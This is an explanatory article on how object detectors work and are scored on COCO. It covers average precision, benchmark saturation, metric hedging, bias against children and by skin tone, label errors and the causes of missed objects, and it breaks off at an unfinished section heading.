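# Why object detectors that score well on benchmarks still fail: documented failure modes and the limits of perception tests

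## How object detectors work and how they are scored

An object detector is a computer vision program that takes an image and returns a list of the objects it finds. For each object, it gives a rectangle around the object (a bounding box), a category name such as "dog" or "bus", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detection is harder than image classification, which gives one label to a whole image, because a detector must also report where each object is and how many there are. Cars, robots, surveillance cameras and augmented-reality software use detectors, often on small devices that have only a few milliseconds to process each frame.

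Modern object detectors are neural networks trained on photographs in which people have marked and named the objects. Researchers rank them by average precision, a single score computed on a fixed set of test photographs. Scores have risen steeply over the past decade, yet detectors near the top of the ranking still miss objects in plain view, mislabel objects with high confidence, and change their output when something elsewhere in the picture moves.

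### From pixels to boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector with nearly every part that later designs kept, changed or removed. An image first passes through the backbone, a network that turns pixels into features, which form a coarse grid of numbers where each cell summarises the patterns around one spot. Ren and colleagues started with two backbones already trained to classify pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Neighbouring cells lie 16 pixels apart in the image, so a 1000 × 600 pixel photograph becomes a grid of about 60 × 40 cells. Each cell's computation draws on a much wider window, 228 pixels across with the larger backbone. Pixels well outside an object's box can therefore affect that box's score.

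At every cell the network places nine anchor boxes, which are fixed reference rectangles in three sizes and three shapes. The 1000 × 600 photograph has roughly 20,000 of them. For each anchor, a small sub-network called the region proposal network outputs a score for whether the anchor holds an object of any kind, and four numbers that shift and resize the anchor to fit the object. The horizontal shift is (x − xₐ)/wₐ and the change in width is log(w/wₐ), where x and w are the predicted box's centre and width, and xₐ and wₐ are the anchor's. The vertical shift and change in height use the same formulas, with vertical positions and heights. For an anchor 128 pixels wide, outputs of 0.25 and 0.41 give a box 32 pixels further right and about one and a half times as wide.

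During training, an anchor counts as a positive example if its overlap with a labelled object is above 0.7 (on the measure defined below) or if it overlaps that object more than any other anchor does. Anchors below 0.3 count as background, and the rest are not used. Because background anchors far outnumber positive ones, each training step uses a random sample of 256 anchors, up to half of them positive.

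Neighbouring anchors often end up on the same object, so the raw output contains many nearly identical boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it beyond a set limit, and repeats with the best remaining box. In Faster R-CNN this leaves about 2,000 candidates, and at test time the top 300 or so go forward as region proposals. A classifier then uses the features under each proposal to give a probability for every category and for "background", while a second box regressor fits the box more closely to the object. A last round of NMS within each category removes the remaining duplicates.

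Ren and colleagues disabled parts of the proposal network to measure what each contributed, using PASCAL VOC 2007, an older test with 20 categories. With 300 proposals and a fixed second stage, the system scored 56.8 percent. When they passed on the anchor boxes without adjusting them, the score fell to 52.1. Using only the 100 top-ranked proposals gave 55.1, compared with 44.6 for 100 picked at random. The ranking therefore matters a good deal, and an object dropped at this stage never reaches the classifier.

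### Two-stage, one-stage and transformer detectors

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict categories and boxes directly at every cell of the grid. The best-known are the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") models, which Jocher, Qiu and colleagues call the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry (*Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). Skipping the proposals saves time, but the classifier then has to process an enormous number of background cells. RetinaNet, an influential one-stage design, needed a modified training objective to keep these cells from dominating training. Many recent one-stage detectors have also dropped anchors and predict each box from the cell itself.

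The grid makes small objects harder to learn. Recent YOLO models learn an object from the grid positions that fall inside its labelled box. Jocher and colleagues point out that an object smaller than the grid spacing may contain no such position and so contribute nothing to training. YOLO26 adds a rule that guarantees every tiny object some positive examples.

The third family began in 2020 with DETR, the detection transformer, which removed both anchors and NMS. A transformer is a network whose elements exchange information through a weighting mechanism called attention. DETR has a fixed number of object queries, which are learned vectors that act as empty slots. Each slot collects information from the whole image and from the other slots, then outputs either one box with a category or "no object". In training, an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of slots and labelled objects with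 the lowest total error, and the correct answer for every unpaired slot is "no object". A second box on the same dog therefore counts as an error, so the network learns to avoid duplicates without a separate clean-up step.

Early DETR models were slow to train. According to *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, a 2021 variant sped up training roughly tenfold by restricting attention to a few sampled points around each target, and RT-DETR (2024) was the first of the family to run in real time. The one-to-one pairing has a separate drawback, which Fan, Fu and colleagues measured in *Match One, Learn with Graph* (2026). For each labelled object, they identified which slot had the best category, centre, size and overlap. For small objects in COCO, the main detection benchmark, these four best results were spread over 2.2 different slots on average,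 although only one slot is paired with the object in training. Letting related slots share information raised their detector's score modestly, from 54.0 to 54.5, which suggests that the scattering explains only part of the difficulty with small objects.

Some detectors now combine features of different families. YOLO26 is a one-stage convolutional detector, but it has a second output branch with one-to-one training and can run without NMS. RF-DETR, a transformer detector (Robinson, Robicheaux et al., *RF-DETR*, 2025), can drop all its decoder layers after training and then works, in effect, as a one-stage detector.

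The detectors described so far can identify only the categories in their training labels. An open-vocabulary detector takes names or phrases as text and looks for image regions whose features match them. A user can ask for a "forklift" without retraining the detector, but results on unusual categories are often poor.

### Counting right and wrong detections

A predicted box almost never coincides exactly with the one a person drew, so scoring needs a rule for what is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

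IoU = area the two boxes share ÷ area they cover together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If a predicted box is the right size but too far to the left, its IoU is still 0.5 when the error is a third of the box's width. An IoU of 0.75 corresponds to an error of one seventh of the width, and 0.95 to an error of less than three percent.

Once the threshold is fixed, at 0.5 for instance, a detection is a true positive if its category is right and its IoU with an object of that category reaches the threshold. Every other detection is a false positive. That includes a second box on an object which a higher-scoring box has already claimed. An object that no correct detection matches is a false negative. Two ratios follow from these counts:

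- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of detections that are right.
- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of objects that the detector found.

A deployed system acts only on detections whose confidence score is above its operating threshold. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds. To calculate it, evaluators first sort every detection of one category across the test set from highest to lowest confidence, then go down the list, recalculating precision and recall after each detection.

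Suppose the test images contain four dogs and a detector returns four "dog" boxes. Three boxes are right and one is wrong, so the detector misses one dog.

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Precision dips at the third detection and then recovers. To smooth out such dips, the calculation gives each recall level the highest precision the detector achieves at that level or any higher one. Here that precision is 1.00 for recall up to 0.50, 0.75 for recall above 0.50 and up to 0.75, and zero beyond that, because the detector doesn't find the fourth dog at any threshold. AP is the area under the resulting step curve, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875, or about 0.69.

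AP depends on where the mistake falls in the ranking. It would have been 0.75 if the wrong box had come last and 0.56 if it had come first. An operating threshold of 0.85 would give two dogs and no false alarm, while a threshold of 0.50 would give three dogs and one false alarm. AP is 0.69 at both thresholds, which is one of several ways it can mislead a buyer.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all categories. COCO, which has 80 categories, also averages over IoU thresholds. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for vision systems, lists these thresholds as 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A COCO score is therefore the mean of 800 AP values. Papers usually multiply it by 100 and often call it "AP". AP50 and AP75 are the scores at single thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75.

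### The COCO benchmark

Lin, Maire and colleagues introduced the COCO (Common Objects in Context) dataset in *Microsoft COCO* (2014) because they thought existing detectors worked fairly well on "iconic" pictures, in which one large object sits unobstructed in the middle of the frame, but badly on everything else. They wanted photographs of ordinary scenes, with objects in the background, half hidden or surrounded by clutter.

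The researchers drew up 272 candidate categories for COCO by combining the 20 from PASCAL VOC, frequent words for visible things, and the answers of several children aged 4 to 8 who were asked to name every object they saw indoors and outdoors. They then voted on the candidates, weighing how common and useful each was, and chose 91. The released benchmark has 80. The 11 omitted categories include shoes and eyeglasses, which were too numerous to outline, and doors, windows and mirrors, which were too ambiguous to label reliably.

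The photographs came from Flickr, a site where amateurs share their pictures. A search for "dog" tends to return portraits of dogs, so Lin and colleagues searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned busier scenes that usually contained other categories too. They kept at most five photographs taken by the same person within a short time. The images contain 7.7 labelled objects on average, compared with fewer than three in PASCAL VOC.

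Crowd workers spent more than 70,000 hours labelling the images. Eight people checked each image for the categories present, and eight more marked the individual objects. One worker then traced each object's outline, which determines its bounding box, and several others judged the tracing. In dense groups, such as a crowd of people or a truckload of bananas, the workers traced the first 10 to 15 objects and marked the rest as a single region, which does not count towards the score. Even the researchers often disagreed about whether a category was present in an image, so the labels are careful human judgements that contain some errors.

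The current version of COCO has 118,287 training images and 5,000 validation images, according to *Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021). It also has 20,288 test images, whose labels the organisers keep private. The validation set contains 36,781 objects. About 30 percent of them are people, but the "person" category counts no more toward the final score than any other.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

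Lau and colleagues list a score of 21.2 for Faster R-CNN on the validation images. The best current systems score about three times as high.

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a backbone of the same name, a network of 7 billion parameters that learned from images without labels. The researchers trained a DETR-type detector of 100 million parameters on top of the backbone, which they left unchanged. They report that this system scored 65.6 on COCO, and 66.1 when it processed each image at several resolutions. The three closest competitors in the same comparison scored between 65.1 and 65.4 at a single resolution. Because systems of different design scored so similarly, the researchers describe performance on COCO as "mostly saturated".

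Detectors fast enough for live video score somewhat lower. In November 2025, Robinson and colleagues reported 60.1 for the largest version of RF-DETR, the first real-time detector to score above 60. In June 2026, Jocher and colleagues reported 57.5 for the largest YOLO26 model. In September 2026, Feng, Liu and colleagues reported in *GTR* that their detector scored 59.4 and needed about two milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card. The same detector scored 56.2 without prior training on Objects365, a larger collection of labelled photographs, so the extra data accounts for part of its score.

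Breaking such scores down by overlap and size makes their meaning clearer. The YOLO26 row uses the figures that Feng and colleagues list.

| Detector | mAP | AP50 | AP75 | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR (2XL) | 60.1 | 78.5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 76.2 |
| GTR (X) | 59.4 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 42.1 | 76.4 |
| YOLO26 (X) | 56.9 | 74.1 | 62.1 | 41.3 | 72.7 |

Much of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from the strict thresholds, under which boxes in roughly the right place get no credit, so a score of 60 does not mean that a detector finds 60 percent of the objects. Each of these detectors scores 17 or 18 points higher at the looser threshold of 0.50. Object size makes a larger difference, with scores for small and large objects more than 30 points apart.

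Gaps of a point or less between detectors deserve little weight. YOLO26 scores 56.9 in one paper and 57.5 in another, and RF-DETR scores 60.1 in its paper but 59.9 on the *RF-DETR* page of Roboflow, the company that developed it. The software setup can change a score far more. Robinson and colleagues retested a medium-sized YOLOv8 model with a published score of 50.2 and got 49.3, or only 47.3 with the lower-precision arithmetic that developers use for speed. With the same arithmetic, another detector, D-FINE, scored 0.5 instead of 55.1 until they changed how they exported the model.

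Robinson and colleagues also object to how detectors are tuned. Because the test labels are private, developers commonly tune their detectors on the 5,000 validation images and then report scores on the same images. D-FINE, whose developers tuned it extensively this way, leads the older RT-DETR by 6 points on COCO among medium-sized models. When the models are trained and tested on each of 100 smaller datasets from varied fields, the lead shrinks to 1 point, and D-FINE falls slightly behind at the 0.50 threshold. The comparison is rough because scores on different datasets do not share a scale, but it is consistent with some of the progress on COCO being specific to COCO.

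### The assumption behind the test

A COCO score estimates how well a detector will do on other photographs gathered in the same way as the test photographs. The estimate applies to a car, a warehouse or a hospital only if the images there resemble those in the test. Lin and colleagues removed near-duplicates and grouped pictures by photographer and date, so that a detector could not score well just because it had been trained on almost the same pictures. But the training and test images still come from the same Flickr searches for the same list of objects. Lau and colleagues note, for example, that COCO has very few underwater photographs because "fish" is not one of its categories.

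The COCO paper contains an early measurement of what happens when the assumption fails. Lin and colleagues trained a pre-neural detector, the Deformable Parts Model, separately on PASCAL VOC and COCO, then tested both versions on the 20 categories the collections share. The version trained on PASCAL fell from 29.6 on PASCAL to 16.9 on COCO. Most of that drop reflects COCO's harder pictures, since the version trained on COCO also did worse there, scoring 19.1 against 26.8 on PASCAL. But each version beat the other on the collection it was trained on, by 2.8 points on PASCAL and 2.2 on COCO, even though both collections contain the same kinds of everyday object and drew photographs from Flickr.

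## What the average precision score leaves out

Average precision can mislead even when the test photographs closely resemble the images a detector will process. Detectors with very similar scores can differ widely in how many false alarms they raise, which objects they miss, and how they perform at the one confidence threshold a working system uses.

### Wrong detections that cost nothing

Adding boxes at the bottom of a detector's ranked list can't lower its AP, and can raise it if one of them is correct. In the earlier example, a detector found three of four dogs with four boxes, and AP was 0.69. Suppose the detector returns fifty more wrong boxes, all with confidence below 0.60. Only 3 of its 54 detections are now right, but AP is still 0.69, because recall stops rising after the last correct detection and the curve ends there. If a 55th box, ranked last, lands on the fourth dog, recall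 reaches 1.00 at a precision of 4/55, or 0.07. That adds 0.25 × 0.07 to the area under the curve, and AP rises to about 0.71.

Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues (2022) call such guesses hedging in *Beyond mAP*. They studied instance segmentation, a task close to detection in which a model both names and outlines each object. Researchers also score it with AP. A model hedges spatially when it returns several slightly shifted copies of one detection, one of which may fit if the first does not. It hedges on category when it reports the same region as both a car and a truck. Both kinds of hedging survive NMS, which works within each category.

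Some design choices raised AP partly through hedging, which means outputting extra guesses. Jena and colleagues found that, for airplanes in COCO, a different version of non-maximum suppression (NMS) gave one model an extra point of AP but tripled its false positives. They also point to DETR, whose developers gained 2 points by making every slot that had output "no object" report its second-highest-scoring class instead. The model then returned 100 objects for every image, even if the image contained none.

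The table compares four models with the same backbone on the COCO validation images. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so a large number of false positives lowers it. The last column counts detections that overlap a labelled object well but assign it the wrong class.

| Model | AP | F1 | Wrong names per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| QueryInst | 41.0 | 19.9 | 2.64 |
| SOLOv2 | 39.0 | 21.6 | 1.05 |
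| Mask R-CNN | 38.6 | 41.7 | 0.56 |
| SOLOv2 with a filter for hedged detections | 37.4 | 45.9 | 0.57 |

Ranking these models by F1 exactly reverses their order by AP. Jena and colleagues designed a filter that checks each detection against a separate map of each pixel's category. It lowered SOLOv2's AP by 1.6 points but more than doubled its F1.

The 2 points of AP that DETR gained by guessing would be enough to change the order of detectors in a comparison. Users can remove low-confidence detections by raising the threshold, which is a fair defence of AP for someone deploying a detector, but it doesn't make comparisons between detectors reliable. A second defence is that a confident mistake should be penalised more than a low-confidence one, and Jena and colleagues agree.

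Jena and colleagues propose reporting two measures alongside AP. Naming Error is the count in the table's last column. Duplicate Confusion measures how much a model's detections of the same category overlap, weighted by confidence. It doesn't use the labels, and a model that detects nothing gets a perfect score of zero, so it is useless on its own. An older alternative, localisation recall precision (LRP), combines box errors, false positives and misses at a stated confidence threshold. According to *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023), LRP fixes some of AP's shortcomings and partly captures spatial hedging.

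### One threshold instead of all of them

AP uses confidence scores only to sort detections. If the dog detector halved all its scores, AP would still be 0.69, but a system with a confidence threshold of 0.50 would find no dogs.

The choice of threshold can also change which detector looks best. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested pedestrian detectors on 194,909 people photographed from vehicles in 31 European cities. They calculated the miss rate, the share of pedestrians a detector misses, at four thresholds.

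| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

When every detection counts, ALFNet misses the second-fewest pedestrians and MGAN misses the most. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, they swap places, so a score of 0.50 means something different for each detector. These figures leave out false alarms, so they don't show which threshold is best for each one.

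Some recent evaluations therefore fix a threshold before testing. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents, reports AP along with F1 and F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall. For each model, the researchers choose the threshold with the best F2 on validation images and keep it for the test. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted robot, includes a plan to report AP together with the share of object encounters that the robot detects in time. One encounter can fill many nearly identical video frames, so counting each frame separately would overstate the amount of evidence.

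A single threshold works across categories only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70 percent of detections with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Calibration is hard to measure for detectors. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a missed object has no confidence score to check, and that the many detections with scores near zero skew the usual measure of calibration error.

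### Large vocabularies and rare categories

AP is supposed to treat each category separately, so a detector could score every banana above 0.5 and every person below it without lowering its AP. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) found that categories do interfere with each other in practice, which allows a different kind of gaming. The paper used LVIS, a relabelling of COCO photographs with 1,203 categories. The standard LVIS evaluation accepts only 300 detections per image to keep the computation manageable.

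In their toy example, a detector can report only two detections. It is perfectly calibrated and has found two objects of category A, each with confidence 1.0, and one of category B, with confidence 0.8. If it reports both A's, it scores 1.0 on A and 0 on B, an average of 0.5. Replacing one of the certain A's with the less certain B raises the expected average to 0.65, because the detector then scores 0.5 on A and an expected 0.8 on B.

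The same trick raises the score on LVIS itself. Dave and colleagues took a detector's output, kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring detections in each category, and then applied the usual limit on detections per image. AP rose from 22.6 to 23.8 overall and from 12.6 to 15.5 on rare categories, although the detector had not changed. They describe a gain of that size as typical of a new method at a major conference.

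AP-Fixed, the main proposed remedy, replaces the per-image limit on detections with a limit of 10,000 per category across the whole test set. Several published gains were smaller under this metric. Training objectives designed for rare categories had raised AP by as much as 2.4 points, but none raised AP-Fixed by more than 0.8. A two-phase training method raised AP by 1.3 points but AP-Fixed by only 0.1. Larger backbones kept most of their advantage, with the best raising AP-Fixed by 3.2 points, compared with 3.9 for AP. On COCO, which has 80 categories, raising the limit from 100 detections per image to 10,000 changed AP by only 0.1, so the per-image limit mainly affects scores on datasets with many categories. AP-Fixed doesn't address hedging, because wrong detections at the end of the list still don't lower the score.

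Dave and colleagues propose AP-Pool for applications that compare confidence across categories. It ranks the detections of all categories in one list. Calibrating each category's scores separately raised overall AP-Pool from 27.8 to 29.5 but lowered it for rare categories from 16.1 to 13.1, probably because they have too few examples to calibrate on.

Such weaknesses are hard to see in an overall average. Under the standard evaluation, the detector with an AP of 22.6 scored 28.6 on frequent categories and 12.6 on rare ones. Scores for rare categories are also less reliable, because one extra correct detection can change them substantially. COCO weights all categories equally, so if a detector's AP for a common object such as "person" fell by 40 points, its overall score would fall by only half a point.

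### Children and skin tone

Even the score for "person" averages over groups that detectors miss at different rates. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled the people in an established pedestrian test as children or adults and compared published results for 33 detectors. The 24 best detectors all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. The test included only 589 people, 7 percent of them children, and Brandão was the only annotator. Most of the detectors also predated neural networks.

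Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) confirmed the pattern with neural networks in a larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. They tested eight detectors on street photographs with 19,524 labelled adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 percent of the children and 23.8 percent of the adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate of the eight, missed 26.1 percent of children and 5.2 percent of adults. The miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. At night, the average miss rates rose to 63.2 percent for children and 37.7 percent for adults.

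Size probably explains much of why detectors miss children more often than adults. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. Brandão adds that children run, bend and sit more than adults do, and appear less often in the training photographs. The risk to children is the same whatever the cause, and a detector's overall miss rate barely reflects it when only 3 percent of the labelled people are children.

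Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors more often miss pedestrians seen from the side, as they usually are when crossing in front of a car, and pedestrians standing with their legs together.

The evidence on skin tone is much less consistent. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared eight detectors on lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in American street scenes. At an IoU threshold of 0.50, average AP was 92.0 for the lighter group and 91.4 for the darker group. At 0.75, the scores were 67.1 and 55.9. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. The gap persisted when the researchers left out partly hidden people. But the darker group contained only 100 people, and the researchers calculated that its AP could be off by as much as 17 points.

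Georgia Tech acknowledged the criticism that its three researchers had not tested the models used in self-driving cars. Companies keep those models private. *ICON²* (2023) raises a different objection, that comparisons across skin tones lack a consistent way to separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of other differences between the images.

Later results have mostly shown small gaps, in both directions. Li and colleagues first reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often, by 7.5 percentage points. In a revised version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors missed lighter-skinned pedestrians more often, by an average of 0.4 points. Both versions cover the same eight detectors and 3,513 skin-tone labels, so the change presumably comes from how the researchers ran the test. On *FACET* (2023), a benchmark with a ten-step scale of skin tone, a DETR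 model found 99.0 percent of people with the lightest skin and 98.2 percent of those with the darkest at an IoU of 0.50. At 0.75 the figures were 93.3 and 90.1, so the difference was again mainly in how well the boxes fit. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that YOLO11 had slightly better recall for darker skin on the same benchmark, and concludes that the model showed no significant bias.

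### Errors in the answer key

All these scores treat the human labels as correct, although COCO's labels contain many errors. *Seeing without Looking* (2019), a study of how to adjust confidence scores to maximise AP, notes that the labels often omit many of the apples, books, cars or people in crowded images. If a detector finds an unlabelled book, that detection counts as a false positive.

In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024), Singh, Yadav and colleagues inspected thousands of the object outlines from which COCO's boxes are derived. Many were coarse because workers had traced objects with straight lines between clicks. Some outlines of dining tables included the dishes on them, and others did not. Workers had sometimes marked a whole bunch of bananas as one banana. The validation set also contained 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines, often with different labels, such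 as "chair" and "couch" for the same armchair.

The researchers corrected these errors in a new version, COCO-ReM. They redrew the outlines with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a program that outlines whatever object a user indicates. They then checked every outline in the validation set by eye and repaired about 900. They also added missing objects from LVIS and from the output of detectors trained on LVIS. The validation set grew from 36,781 objects to 40,689.

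Singh and colleagues then rescored fifty existing models against their new outlines. All fifty scored higher, the best by 7.7 points, and many changed rank. DETR-based models overtook models that first predict a box and then fill in the outline. For example, a box-based version of ViTDet beat a version of Mask2Former, which is DETR-based, on the old labels even though Mask2Former's outlines were visibly sharper, but lost to it on the new ones.

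Most of the change in score came from the redrawn outlines. For four strong models, the average score rose from 49.6 to 57.3 when the researchers replaced only the outlines, then fell to 55.6 when they added objects from LVIS. The old and new labels gave similar scores at an IoU of 0.50, so the loose outlines had mainly distorted scores at stricter thresholds. Scores fell in 11 categories, partly because the models had learned COCO's mistakes. For instance, they filled in the holes in scissor handles, as the original labels do.

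These results apply only partly to bounding boxes. A hole in a scissor handle doesn't change the box around the scissors, so box scores should shift less. The new outlines may also favour models whose style resembles that of SAM, the program that drew most of them. In support of SAM, Singh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred its outlines to those of a ViTDet model with a higher COCO score. Zimmermann and colleagues, who reassessed COCO at about the same time, avoided this possible bias by having people redraw the outlines.

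### An estimated ceiling for COCO

A score of 100 may be out of reach if labels are imperfect and some objects are hard to name. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (Borji, 2020) estimates the highest attainable score on COCO at 78.2. The best detector in its comparison scored 46.9.

To get this figure, Borji separated naming objects from finding them. Borji trained an image classifier, ResNet152, to name objects cropped from the COCO training photographs, then ran it on the human-drawn boxes from the validation set. Its answers were scored as detections, with its confidence as the detection score. Because every box was perfect, the result was the same at every IoU threshold and only naming errors could lower it. The classifier named 86.7 percent of the objects correctly. Its AP was 84.6 on large objects and 63.5 on small ones. Borji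 also tried running the classifier on several shifted boxes around each object and keeping the most confident answer, but this lowered the overall score to 76.9.

The overall estimate of 78.2 is still above the best COCO score reported here, the DINOv3 system's 66.1, but it was never a strict limit. Detectors in 2020 already beat it on snowboards, toothbrushes and toasters. At the 0.50 threshold, RF-DETR now slightly exceeds it across all categories with a score of 78.5, even though RF-DETR has to find the objects itself. Borji found that the estimate rises with classifier accuracy, so a stronger classifier than ResNet152 would probably have raised it. At the strictest IoU thresholds, the practical limit may instead be lower than 78.2, because a detector would have to reproduce the human annotators' boxes almost exactly, including their mistakes.

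## Where inside the detector objects are lost

AP does not show why a detector fails. Loose boxes, wrong labels, false alarms and missed objects can all produce the same score, but each needs a different fix. Researchers first sorted errors using only the detector's output. Others later traced missed objects back through the network to the stage that lost them, and found that inferring the stage from the output alone often gives the wrong answer.

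### Sorting mistakes by type

In *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012) sorted the most confident false positives of two pre-neural detectors on PASCAL VOC into four types: badly placed or duplicate boxes, confusion with a similar category (a cat reported as a dog), confusion with a dissimilar category, and boxes on background. Similar categories accounted for 63 percent of one detector's confident mistakes about animals, and background for only 9 percent, even though background offers by far the most opportunities for error. Deleting every background mistake would have raised AP for animals by about 2 points. Hoiem and colleagues warned that a large improvement in one respect may barely change the overall score.

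Their summary covered only false positives. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) is a free tool that sorts both false positives and misses into six types. It needs only a detector's output and the labels, so it works with any detector.

| Error type | Category | IoU with a labelled object | How TIDE fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Wrong | At least 0.5 | Corrects the category |
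| Localisation | Right | 0.1 to 0.5 | Moves the box into place |
| Both | Wrong | 0.1 to 0.5 | Deletes the detection |
| Duplicate | Right | At least 0.5, but a higher-scoring box has claimed the object | Deletes the detection |
| Background | Any | Below 0.1 for every object | Deletes the detection |
| Missed object | None | No classification or localisation error accounts for the miss | Removes the object from the count |

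To measure how much each type of error lowers AP, TIDE fixes all errors of that type, leaves the rest alone, and recalculates AP. In the earlier dog example, a detector found three of four dogs, its third box was wrong, and AP was 0.69. If the wrong box lies on empty grass, deleting it raises AP to 0.75, so the background error lowers AP by 0.06. Removing the missed dog from the count raises AP to 0.92, so the miss lowers AP by 0.23. If the wrong box instead covers part of the fourth dog, TIDE records one localisation error and no missed object, and moving the box into place raises AP to 1.00.

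Older software fixed the error types one after another and kept each fix in place, so the results depended on the order. If the missed dog is fixed first, deleting the background box adds 0.08 instead of 0.06, because recall is higher and the gain in precision applies over a wider range of it. When Bolya and colleagues swapped two steps in COCO's own analysis program, the apparent effect of background errors became much smaller. An earlier study that Borji co-wrote had fixed errors in sequence and concluded that background errors mattered most, which Bolya and colleagues call dubious. The drawback of fixing each error type separately is that the gains do not add up to the full shortfall from 100.

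On COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.50, Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, lost the most points to missed objects (7.0) and localisation errors (6.2). It lost 4.1 points to background errors and 3.3 to classification errors. At a threshold of 0.90, it lost 55.1 points to localisation errors, and its other losses were minor.

TIDE can also show side effects that are not visible in AP alone. One modification to Mask R-CNN, which rescores each outline by how well it is predicted to fit the object, raised AP50 for outlines by only 0.2 points. The AP lost to localisation errors fell from 9.3 to 7.8 points, but the loss from background errors rose from 4.5 to 5.1 and the loss from classification errors rose from 3.1 to 3.6.

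Some of these mistakes come from the labels. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident errors of each type and found that 57 of the background errors and 32 of the localisation errors were due to wrong or ambiguous labels. The ambiguous cases included mannequins, reflections and a sculpture of a cat.

### Five ways to miss an object

TIDE describes what came out of the detector, and an object with no box near it looks the same whichever component failed. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, examined the boxes and scores inside Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, the two-stage and one-stage designs described earlier. They identified five ways in which these detectors can lose an object:

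- **No proposal.** No candidate box overlaps the object well enough. In Faster R-CNN, either the adjusted anchors all fit badly, or the ones that fit rank too low to go forward.
- **Bad box regression.** A candidate box fits the object, but the later adjustment moves it off.
- **Wrong category.** A box fits the object, but the classifier gives a high score to another category, such as "cup" for a bottle.
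- **Background.** Boxes fit the object, but the classifier gives none of them a high score for any category.
- **Suppression.** A box has the right place and the right name, but NMS deletes it because a worse-fitting box of the same category has a higher score. Miller and colleagues call this a failure of classifier calibration, since the better box should have had the better score.

Their algorithm traces each missed object backwards from the end of the process. In the table below, a box "fits" if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5, and a score is "high" if it is at least 0.3. The first true statement determines the cause of the miss. The last two columns give each cause's share of all misses on the COCO validation images.

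| Tests, in order | Cause | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adjusted box fits and has a high score for the right category | Suppression | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| An adjusted box fits and has a high score for a wrong category | Wrong category | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| An adjusted box fits, but no such box has a high score for any category | Background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| No adjusted box fits, but a proposal did | Bad box regression | 2.5% | 0.1% |
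| No proposal fits | No proposal | 20.0% | 5.9% |

Faster R-CNN missed 28.8 percent of the 36,335 objects, and RetinaNet missed 32.7 percent. In most of these misses, the detector had a box in the right place but discarded it because of the classifier's scores. The first three causes are all of this kind, and together they account for 77.5 percent of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94 percent of RetinaNet's.

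The difference between the two detectors comes largely from their design. For a 640 × 480 image, Faster R-CNN passes 1,000 proposals to its classifier, while RetinaNet treats all 163,206 of its anchors as proposals. With so many boxes, at least one usually fits each object, so RetinaNet rarely misses objects at the proposal stage. But its classifier has to reject far more background, and in doing so rejects more real objects.

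The threshold also affects the shares. Miller and colleagues report results only at 0.3, so an object whose best box scores 0.29 for the right category counts as a background miss, although a slightly lower threshold would have recovered it. "Taken for background" therefore covers objects that scored just below the threshold as well as objects that scored very low.

Replacing Faster R-CNN's 50-layer backbone with a stronger 101-layer one lowered the miss rate on COCO from 30.0 to 27.6 percent (the paper elsewhere gives the first figure as 28.8), but the background share barely changed, from 58.2 to 58.9 percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the causes of misses depend mostly on the detector's design or training, and much less on the features it receives.

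### Why a badly placed box can be a classifier error

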